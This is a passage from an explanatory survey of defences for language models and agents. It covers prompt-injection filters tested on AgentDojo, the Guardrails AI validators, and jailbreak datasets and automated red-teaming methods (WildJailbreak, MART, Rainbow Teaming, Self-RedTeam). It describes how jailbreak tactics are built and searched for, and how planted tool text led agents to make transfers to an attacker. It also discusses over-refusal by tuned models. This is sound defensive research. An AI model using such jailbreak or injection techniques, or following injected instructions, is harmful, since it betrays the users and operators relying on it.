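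The loss of completed tasks, which Chennabasappa and colleagues call modest, is larger relative to the number of attacks stopped when attacks are rare. For a hypothetical agent that meets one attack in every 1,000 runs, these rates imply that the full stack would lose about 320 completed tasks for each successful attack it stopped, while PromptGuard alone would lose about 70. The higher loss may be acceptable for an agent that can transfer money, but it is harder to justify for one that only recommends hotels.

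AlignmentCheck did better on Meta's own benchmark of 600 scenarios, half of them harmless. With Llama 4 Maverick it detected over 83% of the attacks and wrongly flagged 2.5% of the harmless scenarios. On AgentDojo it flagged nearly 10% of the harmless runs that the agents had completed. AlignmentCheck can make a mistake at any step of a run, which may explain part of the difference.

A replay can't show what an agent would have done after an alarm. An agent that loses one poisoned page might still finish planning the trip, but the test can't record that. The completion figures come only from runs without an attack.

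AlignmentCheck is roughly ten times slower than PromptGuard. On an Nvidia A100 GPU, PromptGuard takes 92 milliseconds to classify 512 tokens, and its smaller version takes 19. The smaller version cut successful attacks by 41% without reducing the number of completed tasks. For AlignmentCheck, Chennabasappa and colleagues print one record with two timings, 0.86 and 1.49 seconds. At those speeds, a seven-step task would take six to ten seconds longer if the agent waited for every check to finish.

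AlignmentCheck's prompt also grows as the task goes on. According to the *LlamaFirewall* page on PyPI, the public index of Python packages, the standard set-up requires an access key for Together, an outside company that hosts models. A bank might hesitate to send its customers' requests to an outside company.

### Newer models and independent tests

The attack in Meta's test is much weaker against newer models. *AutoDojo* (2026) reports that AgentDojo's fixed attack succeeded less than 10% of the time against DeepSeek-v4-Pro with no defence. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) found no successes on the older test cases it selected, but 17.5% of newly generated cases succeeded without a defence. So the drop from 17.6% to 1.75% is weak evidence of how much LlamaFirewall would add to a current agent. It might add less against old attacks, and these figures don't measure its effect on new ones.

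Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) argue in *AgentDyn* that AgentDojo's tasks are too simple. An agent can plan 91 of the 97 tasks in advance, and the tool outputs contain few legitimate instructions, so a defence can score well by treating every instruction in them as an attack. Real websites contain many legitimate instructions, such as a notice to log in before paying. *AgentDyn* includes such instructions in 60 open-ended tasks that average 7.1 steps, and combines the tasks with attacks to make 560 test cases.

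They list PromptGuard 2 among the defences that gave too little security on these cases. Two other filters, ProtectAI and PIGuard, by contrast, confused helpful instructions with malicious ones, so almost no tasks got done. Meta's decision to look only for explicit jailbreaks probably kept PromptGuard from having this problem, but also made it miss more attacks.

*Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026) tested PromptGuard inside LlamaFirewall as a check on tool results in three AgentDojo banking tasks. All 12 runs with the scanner had the same actions and outcomes as the matching runs without it. Six of the 12 included an attack. The planted text reached the agent in four of those six, and in all four the agent made the simulated transfer to the attacker. Six attacked runs are far too few to estimate a rate, and the test left out AlignmentCheck, the component meant to detect an unrequested payment.

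There is less independent evidence on AlignmentCheck. In *Taxonomy, Evaluation and Exploitation of IPI-Centric LLM Agent Defense Frameworks*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2025) class it with defences that depend on an LLM's judgement. They identify misjudgements by such LLMs as one of six root causes of failure across the defences they studied.

Meta planned to make AlignmentCheck faster by training a smaller model to imitate the large one, and to extend LlamaFirewall to images and audio. The package has changed little since. PyPI's *recent updates for llamafirewall* (2025) dates version 1.0.3 to 29 May 2025, and piwheels' *llamafirewall*, a page last updated on 13 May 2026, lists nothing newer. Users download the classifiers separately, so Meta could update them without a new package release.

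### Guardrails AI: validators and repairs

Guardrails AI is a Python toolkit from a company of the same name. Developers attach its checks, called *validators*, to a model's input or output. A validator inspects a value and returns either a pass or a failure, with an error message and sometimes a corrected value for a failure. The survey *AI Safety Landscape for Large Language Models* (2024) describes a public hub where developers can download validators for particular risks and contribute their own.

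The toolkit can also require a specific output format. In an example from Guardrails AI (2023), the output must be a film record with a name, a director and a whole-number release year. A paragraph about the film would be harmless, but it would break any program that expected the record.

The developer chooses what happens when an output fails a validator's check. The toolkit can raise an error that interrupts the program, return nothing, or log the failure and carry on. It can also repair the output with a fixed rule, or ask the model again with the validator's error message included.

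Guardrails AI's *OnFail Actions* illustrates the choices with a toy validator that bans two swear words. Suppose the model returns "damn you!":

| Action on failure | Result | Model calls |
|---|---|---|
| Raise an error | The application decides what to show | 1 |
| Return nothing | No answer | 1 |
| Fix | "you!" | 1 |
| Ask again, and the second answer passes | A new answer | 2 |
| Fix, check again, and ask again only if that fails | "you!" | 1 |

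The fixed output passes, though it is useless, because the validator checks only for banned words. The validator also matches parts of words, so it would turn "damnation" into "ation". Asking the model again should give a better answer, but it takes one extra call and roughly doubles the wait. Each further failure or false alarm adds another call.

Fixes work better when the validator knows exactly what to replace. One of Guardrails AI's examples detects personal data and replaces a name and an email address with placeholders. The edited sentence still makes sense, and the fix doesn't need another call to the model.

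For more complex applications, Guardrails AI recommends raising errors instead of fixing the output or asking the model again. The application can then respond differently depending on which validator failed. This gives developers more control, but they have to write those responses themselves.

*No Free Lunch With Guardrails* (Kumar, Birur and colleagues, 2025) compared Guardrails AI with several commercial guardrails and found that stronger security often made a system less usable. The researchers work for Enkrypt AI, whose own product was in the comparison, so the test was not independent.

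Installing a guardrail also means trusting whoever distributes it. On 11 May 2026, an attacker published a malicious version of the Guardrails AI package, 0.10.1, on PyPI. According to NIST's *CVE-2026-45758* (2026), security researchers identified it within about two hours, and PyPI quarantined it. The maintainers found no evidence that user data had leaked through their own systems, but they advised anyone who had installed 0.10.1 to replace every password and access key that the affected machine could reach. Versions 0.10.0 and 0.10.2 were safe.

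### Stacks and flows

A stack of checks is poor at enforcing the order of events, such as the bank's rule that its assistant asks for identification before discussing an account. If a customer asks for a balance, a validator that reads only the reply will pass a polite, correct answer even if the assistant never asked for identification. AlignmentCheck also reads the earlier steps, but it may not flag the lookup because it serves the customer's request. Without a flow, the bank would have to write the rule into its own code or a custom check.

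Flows are weaker when developers can't list the cases in advance, such as every action that might be unrelated to a user's request. AlignmentCheck doesn't need a list because it checks actions against the request itself. Colang also has no notation for insecure database queries, so a flow would have to call a separate program to find them.

Developers can also combine the two designs. NewReleases' *NVIDIA-NeMo/Guardrails v0.16.0*, a copy of NVIDIA's release notes, lists a guide to using Guardrails AI with NeMo Guardrails. The bank could keep its identification rule in a flow and use a validator to mask account numbers.

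## WildJailbreak: synthetic attacks and refusals for tuning a model

Safety tuning changes the model itself, unlike LlamaFirewall and Guardrails AI. In June 2024 the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit laboratory, released WildJailbreak, a safety-tuning dataset of 262,000 prompt-response pairs, all written by models. In *The Ai2 Safety Toolkit*, Dziri (2024) presents the dataset as an open resource for researchers and companies, released with the WildGuard classifier.

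Earlier public data for safety tuning contained few jailbreaks. *WILDTEAMING at Scale*, the WildJailbreak paper, counts the *tactics* in each prompt, meaning the separate devices that disguise a request or pressure the model. Prompts in three earlier public collections averaged about two tactics, while attacks by real users averaged more than six.

### From chat logs to new attacks

To find the 16,850 adversarial prompts in the two chatbot logs, the Ai2 team took single-turn conversations that OpenAI's moderation tool had flagged and gave the prompts to Tulu2-7B, a model with only light safety tuning. They kept the prompts whose replies Llama Guard judged harmful.

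The team read about 200 of these prompts and listed 35 tactics, which include fictional framing and unusual formatting. For every prompt in the whole collection, GPT-4 then extracted the plain request, matched the disguise to known tactics, and defined any new ones. This produced about 105,000 tactics, many of them near-duplicates. Grouping them by similar definitions left roughly 5,700 clusters.

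To make a new attack, the team took a plain harmful request and drew two to seven tactics at random from the 500 most common clusters. GPT-4 or Mixtral, an open model, rewrote the request using those tactics. Two filters then removed rewrites that had drifted off topic or were no longer harmful. In a test on the open model Vicuna-7B, the filters cut the average number of attempts per successful attack from 3.64 to 2.46. The team also thinned out prompts with common openings, because a model might otherwise learn to recognise the opening instead of the attack.

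This method, called WildTeaming, takes little compute because it doesn't optimise each attack against a target. The team estimated that one optimisation method would need about 15 hours on an A100 GPU to produce 30 candidate attacks for a single request. WildTeaming's attacks are also varied, which matters for training data. On Vicuna-7B, its average success rate at finding between one and five distinct attacks within 30 attempts was 88.1%, compared with 59.5% for PAIR, a method in which a model keeps revising one attack.

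### Who decides what is harmful

GPT-4 also wrote the plain harmful requests, guided by 13 risk categories and five hand-picked examples for each. The team trained a classifier to discard the harmless ones and used the same classifier to filter out attacks that were no longer harmful. Most of its training labels came from GPT-4, which judged each prompt four times under different instructions. The team kept a label only if all four judgements agreed.

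Because all four judgements come from one model, they can agree and still be wrong. On 3,091 prompts labelled by people, the classifier correctly classified 90% of the vanilla prompts and 81% of the adversarial ones. The dataset therefore probably contains some harmless prompts paired with refusals and some harmful ones paired with answers.

Other labels are debatable rather than wrong. The paper's examples of harmful prompts include a request to diagnose the user's symptoms and say whether they indicate a psychotic disorder, which a developer of a medical assistant might want the model to answer carefully. Anyone who tunes a model on WildJailbreak adopts GPT-4's judgement and Ai2's categories on thousands of such cases.

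GPT-3.5 wrote the refusals. The team instructed it to decline while being as helpful as possible, for example by warning the user about the request and suggesting a lawful way to reach the same goal. A typical refusal opens with an apology, explains the problem and ends with an alternative.

For disguised requests, the team reused the refusal that GPT-3.5 had written for the plain version. Asking GPT-3.5 to respond to the disguised requests would have been risky because it was easy to jailbreak. Three versions of the model complied with between 44% and 61% of the dataset's test attacks. Reusing the refusal also gives the tuned model the same target whether a request is plain or disguised.

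GPT-3.5 answered the harmless prompts directly. If it wrongly refused one, that refusal could have entered the dataset as the correct response.

### Harmless prompts that look dangerous

The dataset has four parts, two harmful and two harmless:

| Part | Pairs | Prompt | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla harmful | 50,050 | A direct harmful request | Refusal |
| Vanilla benign | 50,050 | A harmless request with alarming words or a sensitive subject | Answer |
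| Adversarial harmful | 82,728 | A harmful request inside a jailbreak | Refusal reused from the vanilla version |
| Adversarial benign | 78,706 | A harmless request written like a jailbreak | Answer |

A model whose safety training consists only of refusals has seen "kill" mostly in prompts it should decline. Refusing every prompt that contains the word fits that training about as well as refusing harmful requests does, so the model may refuse to tell a gardener how to kill weeds in a driveway. Vanilla benign examples counter this because they are harmless prompts that a model would get wrong if it refused based on wording alone. They include words with two meanings, figures of speech, violence in video games and private details of fictional characters.

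Suppose the gardener asks the model to play an old wizard who ignores the rules of ordinary speech and reveals his secret for destroying weeds. The request is just as harmless, but it has the form of a jailbreak. If every elaborate role-play in the training data ends in a refusal, the model can learn to refuse role-play. Adversarial benign examples pair prompts of this form with ordinary answers, so the model has to use the request inside the story to predict the right response.

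The team made these examples by applying the same tactics to the vanilla benign prompts, then kept only the prompts that the harm filter rated low-risk.

### The 2024 tuning experiments

The team tuned Llama 2 7B, a small Meta model from 2023, on 300,000 general instruction examples and 200,000 examples from WildJailbreak, 50,000 from each part. They first removed refusals from the general data because some of these responses began by declining and then complied anyway.

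They measured attack success rate on three sets: direct harmful requests from the public benchmark HarmBench, HarmBench requests inside DAN prompts (the no-rules role-play that NVIDIA's scan also used), and WildJailbreak's own test set of 2,000 attacks. For over-refusal, they used 250 harmless prompts from the benchmark XSTest that contain alarming words, and 250 of their own harmless prompts written like jailbreaks. All figures are percentages, and lower is better.

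| Safety data added | Direct requests | DAN attacks | WildJailbreak attacks | Refused, alarming words | Refused, jailbreak style |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.1 | 66.0 | 71.0 | 8.4 | 0.8 |
| All four parts | 3.1 | 14.0 | 1.7 | 8.8 | 1.6 |
| Both harmful parts | 5.7 | 36.7 | 0.2 | 10.0 | 54.4 |
| Both vanilla parts | 1.9 | 43.7 | 57.5 | 6.4 | 1.2 |
| Vanilla harmful | 5.0 | 49.3 | 58.2 | 10.4 | 2.0 |
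| Both adversarial parts | 20.8 | 16.0 | 2.5 | 6.8 | 2.8 |
| Adversarial harmful | 32.1 | 44.3 | 1.0 | 7.2 | 54.8 |

The adversarial benign examples reduced over-refusal by far the most. A model trained on disguised attacks without these examples refused more than half of the harmless prompts that looked like jailbreaks, and adding them reduced that share to less than 3%.

The vanilla benign examples had a much smaller effect. Adding them to the vanilla harmful ones reduced refusals on XSTest from 26 to 16 of the 250 prompts. This may be because the general instructions contain many ordinary questions, which probably already discourage a model from refusing a prompt because of a single word. The general instructions are unlikely to contain many harmless prompts written like jailbreaks.

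Training on direct requests did little to protect a model against disguised ones. The model trained on both vanilla parts still complied with 57.5% of WildJailbreak's attacks. Training on disguised requests protected better against direct ones, but the model trained on both adversarial parts still complied with 20.8% of them, so a developer needs both kinds of data.

Surprisingly, adding adversarial benign examples to the adversarial harmful ones also seems to have helped against DAN attacks, cutting their success rate from 44.3% to 16.0%. Perhaps the contrast taught the model to detect harmful requests instead of memorising the disguises in its training data. The larger training set could also have contributed.

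Small differences in the table mean little. On direct requests, 3.1% and 1.9% correspond to five and three successes out of 159. The order of the training examples can also affect results. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) gave 75 small base models the same safety tuning, twice each, changing only the order of the examples. The order accounted for 19% of the variation in how often the tuned models complied with jailbreaks. The jump in over-refusal from under 3% to more than 50% is far too large to explain this way.

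Adding WildJailbreak to the tuning data changed the model's general ability little. GPT-4 rated the model's answers above those of an older OpenAI model 74.6% of the time, compared with 75.9% without WildJailbreak. The score on MT-Bench, a test of two-turn conversations, rose from 5.84 to 6.29 out of 10. Accuracy on school mathematics fell from 35% to 33%.

The 1.7% success rate of WildJailbreak's own attacks overstates the protection. The underlying requests came from HarmBench and did not overlap with the training data, but the team disguised them by the same method used for that data, with tactics from the same 500 clusters. The paper calls the test "in-domain". The 14.0% for DAN attacks is a better guide to unfamiliar jailbreaks, although the chat logs probably included prompts of that kind. The 3.1% for direct requests covers only part of HarmBench. The figure for the full benchmark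 was 9.1%, and the model complied with 20% of requests for copyrighted text.

WildJailbreak did far better than the public data available before it. When the team added that earlier data, two collections of human preferences and a set of DAN prompts, to the general instructions, the attack success rate on direct harmful requests rose from 59.1% to 66.0%. The team suspects that the preference data caused the increase, because each "preferred" response was only better than one alternative and could still be a poor response to imitate.

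### How much safety data a model needs

The team repeated the tuning with 150,000 general instructions and varied the amount of WildJailbreak data, drawn equally from the four parts:

| Safety examples | Direct requests | DAN attacks | WildJailbreak attacks | Refused, jailbreak style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69.2% | 74.7% | 72.5% | 0.4% |
| 2,000 | 6.9% | 33.7% | 9.5% | 8.8% |
| 10,000 | 5.0% | 24.7% | 6.0% | 3.6% |
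| 20,000 | 4.4% | 23.0% | 4.6% | 3.6% |
| 60,000 | 2.5% | 14.3% | 2.3% | 3.2% |

Most of the improvement on direct requests came from the first 2,000 examples. This fits a rule of thumb that *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) cites from Bianchi and colleagues, that a model often responds safely to about 95% of toxic prompts if about 5% of its training examples are refusals. Defending against jailbreaks took much more data, and DAN's success rate more than halved again between 2,000 and 60,000 examples.

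Over-refusal was highest with the smallest amount of safety data and fell as more was added. With few examples, a model may learn that jailbreak-like prompts are suspicious before it learns to tell the harmful ones from the harmless ones. The test had only 250 prompts, so the fall from 8.8% to 3.2% is a change from 22 refusals to 8.

The experiments used Llama 2 7B, which is far weaker than current models, so the absolute rates are of little use for predicting how current models behave. The comparison between the four parts is more useful today, because researchers have since repeatedly found that training on refusals without suitable harmless examples causes over-refusal.

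### Later models

Ai2 included WildJailbreak in the training data for Tülu 3, a series of open models and training recipes (*Tulu 3*, 2024). According to Chang and colleagues, Ai2 also used the Tülu 3 recipe for its small model OLMo 2 1B. WildJailbreak is one of three safety datasets in the Tülu 3 data, so these models' safety can't be credited to it alone.

The same safety data can also leave different models with different weaknesses. Chang and colleagues tuned models on the Tülu 3 mixture and tried 91 jailbreak templates on them. Among pairs of models pretrained on the same data with different random seeds, only 27% had the same most effective template, compared with 67% of pairs that differed only in the order of the tuning examples. A developer who reuses WildJailbreak therefore has to test the tuned model for its own weaknesses. These models had only a billion parameters, and larger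 ones might have more similar weaknesses.

Researchers also use WildJailbreak's test set, sometimes to evaluate models trained on the dataset. *ReSI* (2026), which trains on WildJailbreak, rightly labels the test set "in-distribution" and adds other benchmarks for adaptive attacks. Chang and colleagues went further and removed test prompts that overlapped with their training data.

A dataset of jailbreaks can also go out of date. WildJailbreak's tactics came from conversations before mid-2024 that each had a single user message, so it lacks attacks that build up over several messages. But its tactics still worked on several open models from 2025. *Olmo 3* (2025), Ai2's report on a later family of models, found that Qwen 3 32B responded safely to only 12.6% of the harmful test prompts.

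The same report shows why a test needs harmless prompts too. K2-V2, a 70-billion-parameter model, scored 99.6% on the harmful prompts but 5.7% on the harmless ones, so it apparently refused almost anything written like a jailbreak. Between versions 3.0 and 3.1 of Ai2's own Olmo 3 Think 32B, the score on harmful prompts rose from 25.6% to 71.7%, while the score on harmless ones fell only from 99.7% to 92.3%.

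### Attacks absent from the training data

In *Reasoned Safety Alignment*, Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested how well tuning on WildJailbreak protects a model against other attacks. They compared the original Llama 3.1 8B with a version tuned on WildJailbreak and two versions tuned with their own method, ReSA. The second ReSA version used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries responses and is rewarded for good ones. The table gives the share of responses that Llama Guard judged safe.

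| Attack | Before tuning | WildJailbreak | ReSA | ReSA with reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepInception (nested fiction) | 52.4% | 98.4% | 99.4% | 100% |
| GPTFuzzer (varied templates) | 13.7% | 94.3% | 95.5% | 100% |
| TAP (searches for a prompt that works) | 42.5% | 60.4% | 85.0% | 99.7% |
| PAIR (revises after each reply) | 26.2% | 32.9% | 69.7% | 96.8% |

WildJailbreak worked very well against fictional framing and templates, which resemble the tactics in its training data. It barely helped against PAIR and did only a little better against TAP, both of which are adaptive attacks. So a large fixed collection can cover many known tactics and still give little protection from an attacker who keeps trying.

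The tuning also reduced the model's abilities more than tuning did in the 2024 experiments. Its average score on mathematics, coding and general knowledge fell from 61.9% to 54.5%. The 2024 mixture included 300,000 general instructions, which probably helped preserve those skills.

### Refusals that reason about a policy

ReSA keeps many of WildJailbreak's prompts but replaces the responses. In the new responses, the model writes a short summary of the answer it would give, checks the summary against a safety policy, and then answers or refuses. Like output checks, Cao and colleagues' method relies on the idea that harm is easier to recognise in an answer than in a disguised request, but it uses one model for both answering and checking.

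Most models refuse to draft harmful answers, so Dolphin, a model without safety tuning, drafted the answers to harmful prompts. Another model shortened the drafts. Llama 3.3 70B then wrote the safety checks, given the relevant policy for harmful prompts and a list of all the unsafe categories for harmless ones. Filters removed examples with unsuitable drafts or with checks that contradicted their own conclusions. The final dataset has about 80,000 examples, divided into the same four parts as WildJailbreak.

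The new responses seem to account for much of the improvement. A version of ReSA trained on 63,000 examples, all with WildJailbreak prompts, resisted several attacks better than the model tuned on the original 262,000 pairs. Adding attacks generated by PAIR and two other methods to the training data improved resistance further, including to TAP, which was not in that data. Because the training data included PAIR attacks, ReSA's result against PAIR is weaker evidence that it can resist unfamiliar kinds of attack, even though the test used newly generated prompts.

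Llama Guard evaluated the responses and also supplied the safety reward for reinforcement learning, which could have biased the evaluation toward the version trained that way. That version still ranked first on average when two other classifiers evaluated the responses.

OpenAI's *deliberative alignment* also trains a model to reason about a written policy before it responds. Cao and colleagues built their own version, which responded safely to 90.0% of prompts across two kinds of attack, compared with 93.3% for ReSA. Because they reconstructed the method, the comparison shows little about OpenAI's models.

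The extra reasoning increased the time Qwen2.5-7B took on a set of mathematics problems from 58 seconds before tuning to 77 seconds after it. Adding 1,000 ordinary examples without the check taught the model to skip the check for normal questions, which reduced the time to 62 seconds. The developer must also hide the draft from users, because it can contain the harmful answer. Reinforcement learning reduces this risk by rewarding safe drafts as well as safe final answers.

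Cao and colleagues report that 500 examples worked nearly as well as all 80,000. This appears to contradict the 2024 finding that more data keeps helping, but they started with a model already tuned for safety, and the smaller comparison left out TAP and the version of PAIR that adapts to the model under test. Their result is good evidence that a model can learn the format of the check from a few examples, but weaker evidence that 500 are enough against an adaptive attacker.

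### Help in place of refusal

A refusal can be the wrong response even to a dangerous prompt. Someone who mentions self-harm may need support that a stock refusal doesn't offer, so Cao and colleagues wrote supportive responses for 524 self-harm prompts in their training data. For the disguised prompts, they had a model respond to the plain versions, much as Ai2 had reused refusals.

On 153 test prompts about self-harm, two LLM judges preferred the tuned Llama model's responses to plain refusals about 95% of the time. They preferred the tuned Qwen model's responses 88% and 91% of the time. One judge, Llama 3.3 70B, had also written the safety checks in the training data, so it may have favoured responses in that style. The test had no human judges, whose opinion matters most on a subject like this.

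### Refusals in the model's own words

A model tuned on WildJailbreak learns to imitate GPT-3.5's refusals. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) uses the model's own refusals instead. The researchers gave a model each harmful request in plain and disguised form, and kept the cases where it refused the plain form but complied with the disguised one. This left 830 to 1,330 examples for training it to respond to both forms alike. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) applies the same principle with 100 training requests.

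Such training avoids importing another model's wording, and the examples can be regenerated for each new model. But it can only extend refusals the model already makes, because if the model complies with a harmful request in its plain form, there is no refusal to copy.

*ThinkSafe* (2026) also has the model write its own safety examples, which a guard model then filters. Replacing Llama Guard with WildGuard as the filter hardly changed the safety scores of Qwen3-4B. This suggests that the scores don't depend much on the choice of filter, though the two guard models could make some of the same mistakes.

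The structure of a refusal may matter as well as its source. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) studies how this structure affects false refusals. In the older safety dataset it examines, most refusals decline first and then give a reason. The sample refusals in WildJailbreak follow the same pattern, so a model tuned on them is trained to decline before it writes anything about the request.

### Better-matched harmless examples

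*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) supports WildJailbreak's use of harmless lookalikes and suggests that a small number can be enough. It extracts the features of harmful training prompts that come to trigger refusals, then generates harmless prompts with the same features. It compares 248 of these prompts with about 22,000 instructions from Alpaca, a general dataset. In one experiment on a Llama 3 model, safety training with Alpaca raised the refusal rate on a set of harmless prompts from 10% to 67%. The 248 matched prompts gave a much better balance between safety and over-refusal.

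Ordinary questions evidently don't correct a model that has learned to react to particular features, because they rarely contain those features. This is also the most likely reason 300,000 general instructions did not stop Ai2's harmful-only model from refusing the jailbreak-style prompts.

*Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features* (2026) uses three LLM agents to produce such prompts: a generator, a judge and a response writer. The generator starts with an easy harmless prompt and makes it more ambiguous, for example by combining a good intention with a questionable method. More ambiguous examples should teach a model more precisely where the boundary lies, but they are also harder to label. The generator is instructed to write prompts that carry some security risk but are still fundamentally harmless, and people could reasonably disagree about many of those.

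## Rainbow Teaming, MART and Adversarial Arena: attacks generated by search and competition

A developer can generate new attacks against each new version of a model instead of using a fixed collection such as WildJailbreak. MART trains a second model to write them, Rainbow Teaming searches for them across a grid of categories, and Adversarial Arena had university teams compete to produce them. Developers can also use such attacks to train the classifiers that guard a model.

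### One round of MART

*MART* (Multi-round Automatic Red-Teaming), by Ge, Zhou and colleagues (2023), started with a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model tuned on about 3,850 ordinary instructions. One copy became the attacker and another the target.

The team at Meta wrote about 2,400 seed prompts by hand, without answers, and sorted them by topic and style. They kept about 700 for evaluation (752 in the final test set) and used about 1,700 for training. Before the first round, the attacker learned to take one of these prompts and write another with the same topic and style.

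In each round, the attacker receives prompts that worked in the previous round and writes similar ones, which the target answers. Two reward models trained to predict human preferences then score every answer, one for safety and the other for helpfulness.

If an answer's safety score falls below a threshold, the attack has worked, and the team adds the prompt to the attacker's training data, paired with the older prompt it was based on. If an answer scores above a second, higher safety threshold and also above a helpfulness threshold, the team adds it to the target's training data. The team discards the rest, trains both models and starts the next round.

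A successful attack gives the target no safe answer to learn from, so some rounds produced little training data. In the first round, the team collected extra answers by putting a safety warning in front of each prompt. In the last round, they had the target answer each prompt several times.

The table shows the share of answers that the safety reward model judged unsafe:

| Prompts | Before | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
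|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team's test set | 31.4% | 15.4% | 10.1% | 5.9% | 4.8% |
| Anthropic's public test set | 26.7% | 15.1% | 10.0% | 7.3% | 6.9% |
| Attacker's new prompts | – | 29.7% | 31.9% | 20.3% | 10.2% |

The attacker kept up with the target through the second round and then fell behind. By the fourth, so few attacks worked that the team could hardly collect enough data for a fifth, and they stopped. The target had learned to resist this attacker, but other attacks might still have worked. Ge and colleagues suggest adding other attack methods or human red teamers at that point.

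Between the first and fourth rounds, helpfulness fell by 3–4% on the team's own set of 480 ordinary questions and barely changed on the public benchmark AlpacaEval. The team added no extra data to maintain helpfulness.

Retraining the attacker seems to have helped, since an untrained attacker prompted with examples found the fewest weaknesses and produced the least safe target. Attacks that append optimised gibberish to a request worked best in the first round but lost their effect after one round of tuning, probably because they were easy to recognise.

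### Rainbow Teaming's grid

*Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) searches for attacks without training an attacker. It stores prompts in a grid of ten risk categories by ten attack styles, and each cell holds the most effective prompt found so far for its combination. This is a form of *quality-diversity search*, which looks for a good solution of every kind instead of a single best one.

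A two-by-two grid shows how the search works. The invented scores below are the probability, according to Llama Guard, that the target's reply to the stored prompt is unsafe:

| | Role play | Misspellings |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal planning | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Fraud | 0.7 | 0.2 |

The search tends to choose cells with low scores. Suppose it chooses fraud with misspellings. It also picks a stored prompt at random as a starting point, here the one for criminal planning with role play. A language model called the mutator rewrites that prompt to be about fraud, then rewrites the result with misspellings. The search discards the new prompt if its wording is still too close to the original.

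Otherwise, the target answers the new prompt. A judge model compares this answer with the target's answer to the prompt already in the cell, voting several times with the order of the answers swapped. The new prompt replaces the old one only if the judge finds the new answer more unsafe. The other three cells don't change, so one very effective role-play prompt can't replace every prompt in the grid. It can still help to fill other cells, and versions of the search without this reuse found fewer successful attacks.

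The search uses the scores only to choose a cell, and the judge decides which prompt to keep. Samvelyan and colleagues give two reasons for this. Language models' judgments match people's more often when the models compare two answers than when they grade one. A fixed scale also has a maximum, and once a prompt reaches it, a better prompt can't score higher.

After 2,000 steps against Llama 2-chat 7B, 92% of the prompts in the grid worked, according to GPT-4. The team ran the search 15 times to collect 1,500 prompts. They had Llama 2-chat 70B write refusals for 1,200 of them, tuned the 7B model on the results, and kept the other 300 for testing.

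| Attack on Llama 2-chat 7B | Success before tuning | Success after tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 300 held-out prompts, judged by GPT-4 | 92% | 0.3% |
| Same prompts, judged by Llama Guard | 95% | 0.7% |
| New search against the tuned model | 92% | 39% |
| PAIR | 14% | 0% |

The held-out prompts came from searches against the old model, so they were static attacks. When the search could adapt to the tuned model, it still succeeded in 39% of the grid. Samvelyan and colleagues expect further rounds of search and tuning to reduce that rate, but they tested only one round.

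The result against PAIR, which the team did not use for training, is encouraging. But even before the training, PAIR succeeded against Llama 2-chat only 14% of the time. It succeeded far more often against the Llama 3.1 model that Cao and colleagues tuned on WildJailbreak, so the two results are hard to compare.

Tuning reduced general ability only slightly. Accuracy fell from 22.4% to 21.9% on school mathematics and from 41.2% to 40.5% on a test of general knowledge.

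A developer can't save compute by running the search on a weaker model. Prompts found against Mistral 7B worked on Llama 2-chat only 1% of the time, while those found against Llama 2-chat worked on Mistral 64% of the time.

### Adversarial Arena

Most attacks in MART and Rainbow Teaming are single messages, but real attackers can spread a request over a conversation. *MTSA* (2025) applies repeated red teaming to such conversations. *Adversarial Arena* (Goyal, Sahai and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition Amazon used to collect such conversations.

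Ten university teams took part. Five built bots that tried to make a coding assistant write malicious code, write code with security weaknesses or explain a cyberattack in detail. The other five defended an assistant built on the same 8-billion-parameter model. They could retrain it and add guardrails, but any models they added could total no more than 800 million parameters, and an answer could take no longer than 45 seconds.

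In each of four tournaments, every attacker had 200 conversations of up to five exchanges with every defender. Of the 20,000 conversations in total, 19,683 remained after Amazon removed those that failed to run properly. Between tournaments, the teams studied the results and changed their systems.

Amazon's code analyser checked each conversation first. If it found a weakness in the defender's code, the attacker won. Otherwise, three people with cybersecurity experience voted on whether the defender had helped with something malicious.

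Amazon did not rank teams by wins alone:

Attacker's score = attack success rate × diversity / 100

Defender's score = defence success rate × (utility / 100)⁴

Diversity measures how much the wording of a team's successful attacks varies. Utility measures how well the assistant still handles ordinary coding and harmless questions about security, compared with the original model. Because utility is raised to the fourth power, losing it lowers a defender's score sharply. A defender that stops 95% of attacks but keeps only 80% of its utility scores 39, while one that stops 80% and keeps all its utility scores 80.

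To test the data, Goyal and colleagues tuned Mistral-7B-Instruct on conversations in which the defender had behaved safely:

| Test | Training conversations | Before | After | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure code written | 9,942 | 72.60% | 86.01% | 18.47% |
| Malicious requests refused | 13,336 | 57.10% | 73.90% | 29.42% |

The 18.47% that Amazon reports is therefore a gain of 13.4 percentage points, and the 29.42% is a gain of 16.8. Both gains are substantial, but they are measured against a model that had no additional training, so they can't show whether the competition produced better data than a single team or model would have written for the same money.

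### Training attacker and defender together

MART's target model can improve only between rounds, and the attacks can become outdated while it trains. Newer methods update the attacker and defender continuously with reinforcement learning.

*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) introduces Self-RedTeam, which uses one model as both attacker and defender. It starts from 26,000 plain WildJailbreak prompts, half harmful and half harmless. The model disguises a prompt as the attacker, then answers the disguised version as the defender, without seeing the attacker's reasoning. WildGuard labels the result. The defender is rewarded for refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones, and the attacker is rewarded when the defender gets either wrong.

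Liu and colleagues prove that if this contest reaches a *Nash equilibrium*, in which neither side can do better by changing only its own strategy, the defender answers every prompt safely. In the simplified game they analyse, a refusal always scores zero, so the defender can always get at least zero. If any prompt led to an unsafe answer with a negative score, the attacker would switch to that prompt, and the defender would then do better by refusing. The proof defines a safe answer as one the reward model rates as safe. Liu and colleagues also acknowledge that real training is unlikely to reach an exact equilibrium.

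They compared Self-RedTeam with training the defender alone on fixed attacks. Both versions also trained on ordinary answers to preserve the model's conversational ability. The results for Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct are:

| Measure | Original | Fixed attacks | Self-RedTeam |
|---|---|---|---|
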